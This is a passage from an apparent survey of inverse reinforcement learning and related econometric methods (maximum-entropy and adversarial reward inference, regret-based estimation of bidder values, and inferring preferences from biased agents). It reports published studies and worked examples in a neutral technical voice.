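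To find the weights, the observer solves the agent's planning problem with the current weights and predicts the feature totals. The observer then raises the weight of any feature whose total is higher in the agent's record than in the prediction, lowers the weight of any whose total is lower, and repeats until the totals agree. The resulting weights also make the observed choices most probable. The 2008 version measured randomness over whole paths, including chance in the environment. When transitions are uncertain, this biases the predicted behavior toward risk, so in 2010 Ziebart and colleagues switched to a measure that counts only the randomness in the agent's choices.

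Because the method matches the totals, Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies. The weights are also more informative than before, since a constant reward no longer explains all behaviour in this model, as *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Kim and colleagues (2021), points out. From choice frequencies of 69, 25 and 6 per cent in a bandit, the method gives weights of 2.5, 1.5 and 0, up to a constant, which are in the right proportions. This works because the agent in the example chooses by softmax. If the agent always takes A, no finite weights reproduce its record, because the fit keeps improving as A's weight rises, and there is no basis for ranking B and C. When the features are rich enough to express potential shaping, the weights are ambiguous even for a true softmax agent.

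The evidence from applications concerns how well estimated rewards predict routes. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues' model predicted held-out routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers with nearly 80 per cent accuracy. They also describe the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, in Google Maps, which used 110 million trips to fit 360 million parameters and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. A reward can predict routes well without being the right one, as long as it ranks routes correctly on roads much like those in the data.

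The choice between the Bayesian and the maximum-entropy model can change the inferred reward. Suppose a driver can reach the airport by a direct road or through a junction with two onward roads, and all three routes are equally good. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian agent may make a mistake at each choice but plans as if it will make none later. It values the junction by its best onward road, so it takes the direct road half the time. A maximum-entropy agent with a noise level of 1 adds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the junction's value because the junction offers a choice, so it takes the direct road only a third of the time. If an observer sees a driver take the direct road half the time, they will infer that the routes are equally good under the Bayesian model, but that the direct road is better by 0.69 under the maximum-entropy model. The second conclusion looks odd if the two onward roads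 are practically the same road, which is the near-copy problem with softmax again.

### The same model as the economists'

Kang's proof that the maximum-entropy agent chooses like one with Gumbel shocks is short. An agent that values randomness picks probabilities $q_a$ to maximise

$$\sum_a q_a Q(s,a) - \sum_a q_a\log q_a.$$

Because the probabilities must sum to one, the derivative $Q(s,a) - \log q_a - 1$ has to be the same for every action. So $q_a$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, and substituting this back gives a maximum of $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$.

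Now suppose an agent maximises perfectly but receives Gumbel shocks with an average of zero. By McFadden's formula, its choice probabilities are also proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. The largest sum of $Q(s,a)$ and its shock follows a Gumbel distribution with average $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, so both agents attach the same value to being in a state. The equation for $Q$ is therefore the same for both and has only one solution, so they leave the same records.

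The bonus for randomness equals the average shock that the other agent receives from the actions it picks. For the softmax agent with a noise level of 2, the bonus is 1.5 per choice, the difference between the choices' average value to the agent (5.7) and their average reward (4.2). Rawat and Rust doubt that people value randomness for its own sake, but no record of choices can rule it out.

### Adversarial methods and what they recover

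Maximum-entropy fitting requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem every time the reward is adjusted, a practical drawback that *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. Adversarial methods instead train a policy, which generates behaviour, against a discriminator, a classifier that is trained to distinguish the generated behaviour from the agent's. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon used this approach in 2016 to copy behaviour. Their discriminator can't serve as a reward, because it gives a probability of one half everywhere once the copy is perfect.

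In 2017 Justin Fu and colleagues gave the discriminator a form from which they hoped to extract the reward. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, its probability that the step came from the agent is

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad f = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

where $\pi$ is the generating policy. The function $g$ is supposed to become the reward, and $h$ is supposed to absorb any potential shaping. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and improving the policy.

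If training succeeds completely, the policy equals the agent's policy $\pi^*$ and $D$ is one half everywhere, which happens only if $f = \log\pi^*(a\mid s)$. So the discriminator has recovered the logarithm of the agent's choice probabilities. Kang stresses that this is not new, since Hotz and Miller got the same information in 1993 by counting choices.

Splitting $f$ into a reward and a potential takes a further argument. If the true reward depends only on the state and every action has a certain outcome, the log probability equals $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. Write $\delta = g - r$ for the error in the reward and $\Delta = h - V$ for the error in the potential. Setting the two expressions equal gives

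$$\delta(s) - \Delta(s) + \gamma\Delta(s') = 0$$

for every possible step. If the agent can go from $s$ to either of two states, $\Delta$ must be the same at both. If such pairs link all the states together, $\Delta$ is one constant $c$ everywhere, and $g = r + (1-\gamma)c$. The discriminator then does contain the true reward, up to a constant.

Kang shows that the argument needs all its conditions. If $g$ may depend on the action, the ambiguity from potential shaping returns, because any change in $h$ can be offset by a change in $g$. The argument therefore can't be used in most economic applications, where actions have their own costs.

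Uncertain outcomes cause two problems. First, the log probability of an action doesn't depend on the next state, but $h(s')$ does, so an exact match may be impossible. Later versions fix this by replacing $h(s')$ with its expected value. Second, even with this fix, an error in the potential can't be detected if the error's expected value at the next state is the same for every action.

The links between states can fail in ordinary environments. Suppose a robot on a floor tiled like a chessboard must move to a neighbouring tile at every step. Each step takes it to a tile of the other colour, so it never has a choice between colours. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 to the reward of every white tile and subtracting 0.9 from that of every black one leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged. An observer could conclude that the robot prefers white tiles when it doesn't care about colour. Letting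 it stand still would remove the ambiguity. If the robot can never return to its starting tile, its behaviour doesn't determine the reward there either.

The remaining condition is that training converges exactly, but adversarial training is known to be unstable. If it stops early, $f$ depends on the state of both models at that point and does not equal the agent's log probabilities.

Fu and colleagues showed that their rewards can still work when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged ant that lost the use of two legs after training. Ho and Ermon's method failed completely, while a policy trained on the reward from Fu and colleagues' method learned a new way to crawl. This is evidence of transfer, but many rewards that favour moving forward would pass the same test.

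An observer who knows the reward of one action in each state doesn't need to assume that rewards depend only on the state or that the states are linked. When outcomes are certain, the observer can use the log probabilities from a converged discriminator directly in the economists' calculation. Lee and colleagues used adversarial training this way to study serialised fiction.

IQ-Learn, which Divyansh Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, fits the values $Q$ directly, without the contest. Kang proves that every potential-based shaping of the reward fits the behaviour equally well under this method, so a penalty on large rewards determines which reward it returns. GLADIUS, a 2025 method by Kang and colleagues, also fits the values with neural networks but fixes the reward of a reference action, as econometricians do.

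## Inferring values from bidders who only avoid regret, from 2015

The methods so far assume an agent that knows its rewards and chooses the best action, apart from shocks or noise. A company bidding for advertising space beside search results does not fit this assumption well. Its rivals change their bids all day, and it may leave the bidding to software that learns by trial and error. The search engine sees every bid but not what a click is worth to the bidder. It needs that value to forecast how the bidder would respond to new auction rules.

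Earlier estimates of this value assumed equilibrium, in which each bidder's bid is the best reply to the others. The observer can then work out which value would make the observed bid the best one. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, objected that bidders may never reach an equilibrium and that a game can have several. They assumed only that a bidder has low regret, meaning that its bids do almost as well over time as the best fixed bid would have. Many learning algorithms achieve this, so the observer doesn't need to know which one the bidder uses. A bidder in equilibrium has no regret, so the new assumption covers equilibrium as a special case.

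### Bounds from the bids not made

A higher bid wins a better position on the page, which brings more clicks and costs more. If a click is worth $v$, and the bidder gets $P$ clicks per auction at a cost of $C$, it earns $vP - C$ per auction. The observer knows the auction rules and everyone's bids, and can therefore recompute the clicks $P(b')$ and cost $C(b')$ that any fixed bid $b'$ would have brought against the same rival bids. The bidder's regret is at most $\epsilon$ if, for every $b'$,

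$$vP - C \ge vP(b') - C(b') - \epsilon.$$

Writing $\Delta P(b')$ for the extra clicks and $\Delta C(b')$ for the extra cost, this becomes

$$v\,\Delta P(b') \le \Delta C(b') + \epsilon.$$

The extra clicks are worth at most their extra cost plus the allowed regret.

Suppose a higher bid would have brought 0.1 more clicks per auction at an extra cost of 0.05. If the bidder has no regret, a click is worth at most 0.5 to it, because otherwise it would have gained by bidding more. Suppose also that a lower bid would have brought 0.1 fewer clicks and saved 0.03. Then a click is worth at least 0.3. If the observer allows a regret of 0.01, the range widens to between 0.2 and 0.6.

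Each bound moves by the allowed regret divided by the change in clicks. If the alternative bids had changed the clicks by only 0.01, the same regret would have moved each bound by 1 instead of 0.1. Work from 2023 on paying agents proves more generally that small differences in utility cannot be detected when some regret is allowed.

The observer doesn't know the bidder's regret either, since it depends on the value. Nekipelov and colleagues therefore look for all pairs of value and regret, $(v, \epsilon)$, that satisfy every inequality. Each alternative bid excludes the pairs on one side of a straight line, so the remaining set is convex, and its range of values widens as the allowed regret grows. This set resembles the feasible reward set, with the agent's error as a second unknown. Because the observer can see the payments that the bidder weighs against clicks, the values are measured in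 money, a scale that choice frequencies alone could not determine.

Some bidding records are inconsistent with zero regret. If the lower bid would have saved 0.06 instead of 0.03, zero regret would require a click to be worth at least 0.6 and at most 0.5, which is impossible. The smallest regret consistent with that record is 0.005, at a value of 0.55. To get a single estimate, Nekipelov and colleagues choose the value with the smallest regret relative to what the best fixed bid would have earned. But the true value may be a different one, at which the bidder's regret is larger.

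Search engines run too many auctions to recompute them all, so the observer uses a sample of $N$. If the click and cost curves have no jumps or infinitely steep stretches, and extra clicks become steadily more expensive, the error in the estimated set shrinks at least as fast as $(\log N / N)^{1/3}$. Under the equilibrium assumption, the corresponding rate for the value is $N^{-1/3}$. At a million auctions, the first expression is about 2.4 times the second, ignoring constants. At either rate, reducing the error tenfold takes at least a thousand times as many auctions.

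A larger sample doesn't shrink the set of possible values. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, points out that an observer who can recompute every auction has no sampling error but still can't narrow the bidder's value to a single number.

### A week of search advertising

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to bidding data from Microsoft's Bing. They chose nine accounts in one industry whose advertisers changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, and followed every advertisement in those accounts for a week. Bids averaged around 60 per cent of the estimated value of a click. In a typical account, the bids for almost 30 per cent of the advertisements were consistent with some value per click and practically no regret. For the other advertisements, the smallest regret consistent with the bids was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40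 per cent of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that the bidders with high regret were still learning, and one advertisement with high regret did have a steadily rising bid. But the method assumes a fixed value, so a value that changed during the week would also show up as regret. Even bidders with low estimated regret may have had higher actual regret, because each estimate is the smallest regret that any value allows. The study could not test the estimates because nobody outside the companies knew what a click was worth to them.

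### Bidders with assigned values

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2018) could test the method because they had assigned the bidders' values themselves. In the laboratory, 120 people bid in groups of five for advertising positions. Each of the 24 sessions ran 1,500 auctions, one per second for 25 minutes. Each participant was randomly assigned a value of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins per click. Half the participants knew their value, and the rest had to work it out from their earnings.

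Half the sessions used the payment rule common in practice, and half used one called VCG, under which bidding one's true value is always best. Even under VCG, participants kept changing their bids until the end. Nisan and Noti based their estimates on the last 750 auctions, when participants had some experience.

| Payment rule | Estimation method | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | Smallest regret | 23.4% |
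| VCG | Average bid | 23.4% |
| Common rule | Smallest regret | 25.5% |
| Common rule | Best reply to the distribution of rival bids | 28.9% |
| Common rule | Equilibrium with VCG-like prices | 30.6% |

The table gives root-mean-square errors relative to the true value. The regret method did at least as well as the equilibrium methods with weaker assumptions, although only its advantage over the last method in the table was statistically significant. None of the methods was precise. For a participant with a value of 33, an error of 25 per cent is about 8 coins, more than the 6-coin gap between neighbouring values.

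The regret method failed with the participants who had the lowest value. They bid too much and lost more than half of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while those with the highest value lost less than 6 per cent. Under VCG, the typical error was around 40 per cent for the lowest value and 13 per cent for the highest. Under the common rule, estimates of the lowest value averaged 137 per cent of the truth, or about 29 coins instead of 21. The estimates were too high because the method selects a value that would justify the bids, and bids that are too high for a low value can make sense for a higher one. The equilibrium methods also did badly with these participants.

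Nisan and Noti suspect that people with low values grew frustrated with the bottom position, even though it was their best choice, and kept trying to win. Values were assigned at random, so personal traits can't explain the pattern. Some bidders in the Bing data may also have had high regret because they persistently overbid, rather than because they were still learning.

A follow-up paper, *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017), averages over all candidate values instead of choosing the one with the smallest regret. It weights each value in proportion to $e^{-\lambda\,\text{regret}}$, where $\lambda$ sets how quickly the weight falls as regret rises. This improved on the original method, and it was more precise than methods based on Nash equilibrium in both the advertising experiment and simple games with two players and two actions each. However,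 values that imply the same regret get the same weight, so the estimate then depends on which candidates the observer included, much as estimates in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning depend on the prior.

*From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) compared this average with estimators based on psychological models of play, again in two-by-two games. The psychological models had better hit rates, but the weighted average had a lower mean squared error.

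### Predicting the response instead

An observer can sometimes predict an agent's next choice without knowing its exact values. Suppose a bidder without regret chooses between two advertising slots whose prices it sees in advance. It takes slot A when A costs 0.2 more than B, and slot B when A costs 0.3 more. So A is worth between 0.2 and 0.3 more to it than B. That range is enough to predict that the bidder will take A if A next costs 0.1 more.

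*Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2019) extends this to $k$ options whose costs change every round while their average values stay fixed. The algorithm keeps every list of values that fits the past choices within a known limit on regret, then predicts the option that is best under the largest share of those lists. If the agent has no regret, each wrong prediction narrows the remaining range for the difference in value between the predicted and chosen options by at least a fraction $1/(8k)$.

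They prove that, over $T$ rounds, taking the predicted options would give a total regret of at most order

$$k^4\,(f(T)+1)\log T,$$

where $f(T)$ is the limit on the agent's own regret, measured here against the best option in each round. If the best option always leads by a fixed margin, the number of wrong predictions is also limited. The guarantee is weak for short records. With ten options and an agent without regret, the constants in the proof put the limit above a million, so it is informative only after millions of choices. Alaei and colleagues also show that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below $k/4$, which is 2.5 for ten options. The best achievable figure could be anywhere in that wide gap.

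Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, tested predictions on two weeks of Bing data from thousands of bidders. They estimated each bidder's value with the weighted average, which was more stable than the smallest-regret estimate. Predicting bids also required a model of how bidders adjust them, so they tried several standard learning rules. (Methods that use a known learning rule to infer the rewards themselves began in 2019.) Under one rule, the bidder moves its bid a little each hour in the direction that would have raised its earnings. This rule's average error was 12 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for a model in which bidders always choose the bid that would have been best in the previous hour. A random forest, a standard machine learning method, had an error of 10 per cent using past bids alone.

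The ranking changed when Noti and Syrgkanis trained the models on night-time bids and tested them on days when bids were much higher. The learning rule's error was then 16.5 per cent, against 20.3 for the random forest and 19.7 for best replies. Part of its advantage over the random forest came from current click and cost curves, which the random forest did not use. A neural network that also received information from these curves performed almost as well as the learning rule.

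Despite these predictions, one result suggests that the estimated values were wrong. When Noti and Syrgkanis allowed for bidders caring about their advertisement's visibility, as well as clicks and cost, the median error fell from 9.3 to 7.8 per cent. If companies pay partly to be seen, a method that assumes they pay only for clicks will misstate what a click is worth.

### Sellers with hidden costs

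The same inequalities apply to a seller whose prices are public but whose costs are not. In *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, Lomys and Magnolfi (2024) extend the approach from auctions to repeated games in general, including those with private information. They use theoretical limits on how much regret a learning algorithm can still have after a given number of rounds, rather than looking for the smallest regret that fits. Weaker assumptions about the algorithm give wider estimated ranges. On Swappa, a marketplace for used smartphones where, as with Bing, the true costs are unknown, they estimate that the largest sellers' average markups are between $21 and $51 per phone.

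A seller's prices can also be perfectly consistent with low regret under the wrong costs. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose auditing pricing algorithms for collusion by checking whether a seller has low regret under some plausible cost. They use a stricter measure of regret than Nekipelov and colleagues, checking whether the seller could have earned more by replacing each price it used with another. In their example, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and buyers' values for each product are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Competitive prices would be about 0.50 and 0.55, but the sellers can earn more by colluding at 0.60 and 0.66.

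Working backwards from the collusive prices gives costs of about 0.26 and 0.38, at which each seller's price would be the best reply to the other's and neither would have any regret. Even at its true cost of 0.1, the cheaper seller has a regret of only about 3.5 per cent of the best profit it could have made, so an auditor who tolerates that much regret will not notice the collusion.

Hartline, Long and Zhang accept that sellers can pass the audit by acting as if their costs were higher, since a regulator can't see the true ones. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, found the same problem in simulations with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that had settled on prices above the competitive level. Its estimated regret was high when the audit covered only costs close to the true one, but low when the range included much higher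 costs. They conclude that a regulator should investigate which costs are reasonable in the market, which requires evidence beyond the pricing data.

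## Separating goals from mistakes, from 2016

A limit on regret restricts how much reward an agent can lose through its mistakes, but not what kind of mistakes it makes. People's mistakes often follow regular patterns, and an observer who ignores those patterns can take an error for a preference. If someone smokes every day but wishes they could stop, an observer who sees only their choices may conclude that they want to smoke.

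*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015; conference version 2016) added two such patterns to the observer's model: false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward $d$ steps away by $1+kd$, where $k$ measures impatience. A preference between two rewards can therefore reverse as they come closer. For example, many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

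Suppose Alice values lunch at a vegetarian café at 12 and doughnuts at 6, with $k=1$. The nearest doughnut shop is three steps from her door. The café is six steps away in another direction, and the route passes a second doughnut shop after four steps. At her door, the café is worth 12/7 ≈ 1.7 to her and the nearest doughnuts 6/4 = 1.5, so she sets off for the café. Outside the second shop, the doughnuts are worth 6 and the café, two steps further on, is worth 12/3 = 4, so she stops for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues call such an agent naive, because she doesn't foresee the temptation. A sophisticated agent foresees it and compares the nearest doughnuts with a route to the café that avoids the second shop. If that route takes eight steps, an agent with Alice's values would settle for the nearest doughnuts, because the café is worth only 12/9 ≈ 1.3 at the door. An agent that valued the café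 at 15 would take the detour, because the café would then be worth 15/9 ≈ 1.7.

If the model leaves out this bias, the observer has to treat Alice's walk as noise, since someone who wanted doughnuts would have gone to the nearer shop. An observer who knows that she is naive and that $k=1$ can infer that the café is worth between 10.5 and 18 to her. If it were worth less, she would not have set off for it, and if it were worth more, she would not have given in. If the observer doesn't know $k$, the observer can infer only that the café is worth at least a third more than the doughnuts.

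Evans and colleagues infer an agent's preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise level together. In one test, the agent ate at a doughnut chain twice and took a detour to the café once. Their model gave a 59 per cent probability that the agent preferred the café, while a model without the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 per cent chose the café. The margin of error was seven points, so the result is compatible with an even split. Agreement with human judges is also weak evidence of accuracy, because the judges may be wrong.

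The method also works only if the observer considers the right bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student misjudged how long the work would take. An observer who assumes the bias is hyperbolic discounting might wrongly conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

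### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer when the agent's biases are completely unknown. They describe the agent by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which maps reward functions to policies. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and irrationality, and the observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. They assume the observer already knows this policy in every situation, so more data cannot help.

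Every reward function is then compatible with every policy, because for any policy $\pi$ there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R)=\pi$ for every reward function $R$. The table shows this planner and several others applied to Alice.

| Planner | Reward | How to help Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Naive hyperbolic discounting | Café 12, doughnuts 6 | Get her to the café |
| Indifferent: returns Alice's policy for any reward | 0 for everything | Nothing makes a difference |
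| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Alice does, 0 for anything else | Leave her alone |
| Reversed greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Alice does, 0 for anything else | Make her do something else |
| Reversed discounting: flips the sign of the reward, then plans as in the first row | Café −12, doughnuts −6 | Keep her away from both, especially the café |

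All five explanations imply the same behaviour in every situation, not only on this walk. Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and reversed greedy explanations degenerate.

An assistant that acts on the wrong explanation can do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible. Since every reward function fits the agent's behaviour, the observer can't rule that reward function out.

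### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often choose among theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Take any planner and reward that fit the behaviour. A program can run the planner on the reward to get the policy, then add a few lines to turn the policy into a degenerate explanation, such as "the reward is 1 if the action matches the policy and 0 otherwise". If those lines have length $c$, then

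$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(p,R) + c$$

for every compatible pair $(p,R)$, including the simplest. The degenerate pairs are therefore within $c$ of the simplest explanation. Reversing a pair is also cheap, because it takes only two minus signs.

The inequality depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the true explanation could be a single character and all the others could be extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by assuming a reasonable language, in which operations like these are short, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

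The proof also leaves open whether the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. If the shortest program for Alice's behaviour works by running her real planner on her real reward, the true pair is the simplest, and the degenerate pairs are slightly longer because they contain it. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a reasonable account of a human is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that it would have to specify exactly how strong each bias is and explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so the account would contain judgements that the policy doesn't determine. The conjecture is plausible, but much of the argument depends on it.

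Small differences in length matter too, because a simplicity prior typically halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. If the minus signs add 10 bits, the prior favours the unreversed explanation by 1,024 to 1. This doesn't solve the problem of reversed rewards, because the ratio comes entirely from the choice of language. Another language could favour the reversed explanation, and no observation of the agent would correct that preference.

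Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that is indifferent in some states and greedy in others.

The observer therefore needs some assumption about the agent that doesn't come from its behaviour. Softmax choice is a strong assumption of this kind. Weaker ones might restrict the decision rules the agent can follow, as some later work does. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share such assumptions.

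Information about how the agent reaches its decisions could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls with a strong hand. She may want to win money, or she may have judged from her opponent's confidence that his hand is even better and want to flatter him by losing. She is more likely to want the money if her decision procedure calculates odds from the cards, and more likely to want to flatter him if it relies on his behaviour. But to tell which it does, the observer must know what each part of the procedure represents.

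### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn the planner instead of having it specified in advance. They assumed that the agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. This is a strong assumption, since people have different habits for different tasks, and it still doesn't exclude reversed rewards. So they added one of two further assumptions:

- The observer knows the agent's reward in some tasks. The network learns the planner from those tasks, and the observer then uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
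- The agent is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate simulated perfect maximisers, then adjusts its planner and its reward estimates together to fit the real agent.

They simulated twelve kinds of agent moving around 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares. Six made no random errors: a perfect maximiser, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted agent, and agents that over- or underestimated how reliably their moves would succeed. The other six were softmax versions of these. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations. Each score below is the true reward a perfect planner would collect if it planned with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

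| Agent | Assume perfect choice | Assume softmax | Learn, some rewards known | Learn, near-optimal start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Softmax, no other bias | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Naive discounter with softmax | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

On average, learning the planner was better than assuming either standard model. But the network was an imprecise planner, and in some cases this lowered the score more than the biases did. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner with no built-in biases, the score for the perfect maximiser rose to 98.1 per cent. The score for the naive discounter was 96.1 per cent, higher than with any of the learning methods, even though the exact planner ignored the bias. The score for the unbiased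 softmax agent, however, was only 8.7 per cent.

Without the near-optimal start, joint learning's score fell to 2.6 per cent. Yet this version best predicted the agents' moves when the walls changed but the rewards stayed the same. It predicted 72 per cent of the perfect maximiser's moves, compared with 64 per cent with the near-optimal start. Its score was 2.6 per cent for all twelve agents, which suggests that the network had learned to predict behaviour with little use of the reward, much like an indifferent planner. Accurate predictions in new situations therefore don't show that the inferred reward is correct.

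### When the assumed model is wrong

Standard methods still assume that people choose rationally. In their August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust describe this assumption as the shared starting point of structural econometrics and inverse reinforcement learning. How much harm the assumption causes depends on the bias.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated agents with many different biases. When the observer wrongly assumed softmax choice, the inferred rewards could be worse than its initial guess. The inferred rewards were often much better when the observer knew the type of bias, even without knowing its strength.

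They also found that a bias can make behaviour more informative if the observer models it correctly. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the probability of the true reward stayed at about 25 per cent. For drivers who planned only three steps ahead, it typically rose to about 50 per cent. Alice's lapse is informative for the same reason. If a walker without her bias reached the café, the observer would learn only that it was worth more than the doughnuts, while Alice's lapse also sets an upper limit on its value.

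In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a small error in the model of the agent can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the agent's true choice probabilities to the assumed ones.

In the worst case, a small error in the assumed model of the agent can produce a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose an agent picks numbers between 0 and 1, and a reward parameter $\theta$ determines whether it prefers low numbers ($\theta$ near 0) or high ones ($\theta$ near 1). This agent prefers low numbers but greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. If it picks 1, an observer who doesn't know about the bias infers that $\theta$ is near 1, the opposite of the true preference. Yet if the interval is narrow enough,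 the agent's true choice probabilities are almost identical overall to the ones the observer assumes. Hong and colleagues prove that such an agent exists for any assumed model and any finite record of choices, provided the actions are continuous. But the bias has to fall exactly where the observed choices are, and an agent like this would almost never pick a number from so narrow an interval.

They also prove a more encouraging result. It requires the logarithm of each choice probability to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, at a rate of at least $c$. If $\theta^*$ is the true parameter, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one and $D$ the divergence at the true reward, averaged over the states the agent visits, the expected squared error satisfies

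$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D.$$

With unlimited data, the inferred parameter gives the best fit the assumed model can achieve, and the curvature makes the fit at the true parameter worse by at least $\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$. The fit there is worse by at most $D$, because no model predicts the agent better on average than the agent's own probabilities do. Together, these two limits give the bound. Since it bounds the squared error, halving the error bound requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

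The bound is only useful if $c$ is not too small. Suppose the observer of the earlier softmax agent knows that A and B are worth 5 and 3 and that C is worth between 0 and 5. At a noise level of 2, a divergence of 0.01 corresponds to errors of a few percentage points, and the error in C's value is at most about 1.2. At a noise level of 0.5, the agent almost never picks C, and the same divergence gives a limit of 10.6, which is more than the whole range of possible values. If the rewards allow potential shaping, $c$ is zero and there is no limit.

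Hong and colleagues derive further bounds for agents that have false beliefs about transitions or use the wrong discount factor. The bounds grow in proportion to the bias but can be very loose. In one of their environments, with five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, the bound on the divergence is 100,000 times the error in the transition probabilities.

Their experiments are more reassuring. In simulated grids, some agents underestimated the risk of slipping and others were too short-sighted. In a game called Lunar Lander, the observer had to infer the landing pad's location from how an agent flew. In both, small divergences led to small reward errors. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. They trained a policy to imitate these players, and the reward error fell as they gradually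 moved the observer's model from near-perfect play towards that policy. The evidence is limited because each experiment had only one unknown number, which avoids most of the ambiguity in rewards. The human test also treated the imitation policy as the true agent, so the model was moving towards the right answer. An independently built model of the players might not improve so smoothly.

### Which errors each model tolerates

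In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors are harmless when the observer has unlimited data. They counted an error as harmless if the inferred reward had the same optimal policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, ranked all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
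|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | None | None |
| Softmax | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong noise level only |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | A wrong noise level only |

Suppose an agent values A, B and C at 5, 3 and 0, but picks them 60, 10 and 30 per cent of the time because C is next to A on the menu and the agent sometimes points to the wrong line. An observer who knows that A is worth 5 and assumes softmax choice with a noise level of 2 infers that B is worth 1.4 and C is worth 3.6. The observer correctly ranks A first, so an assistant using these estimates does no harm by ordering A. If A sells out, the assistant orders C, the option the agent values least.

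The softmax row applies when the observer has the right discount factor and transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove that if either is wrong, none of the three models can guarantee even the right optimal policies, except in trivial environments. They found the result for the discount factor surprising, since researchers often choose that factor somewhat arbitrarily.

For example, suppose a softmax agent chooses between a reward of 10 now and a reward of 15 in five steps. If its discount factor is 0.9, it values the later reward at 8.9, so it usually takes the 10. An observer who knows that the immediate reward is 10 but assumes a discount factor of 0.99 infers that the later reward is 9.3 instead of 15. If the delay falls to one step, the observer predicts that the agent will still prefer the 10, but the agent values the later reward at 13.5 and usually waits. The running costs that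 Rust estimated in the bus study were similarly sensitive to the discount factor.

These theorems require the inferred reward to give exactly the right optimal policies or ranking of policies, so they treat slight and serious errors the same. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces this yes-or-no standard with a distance between rewards that ranges from 0 to 1 and is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the model of the agent's behavior can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

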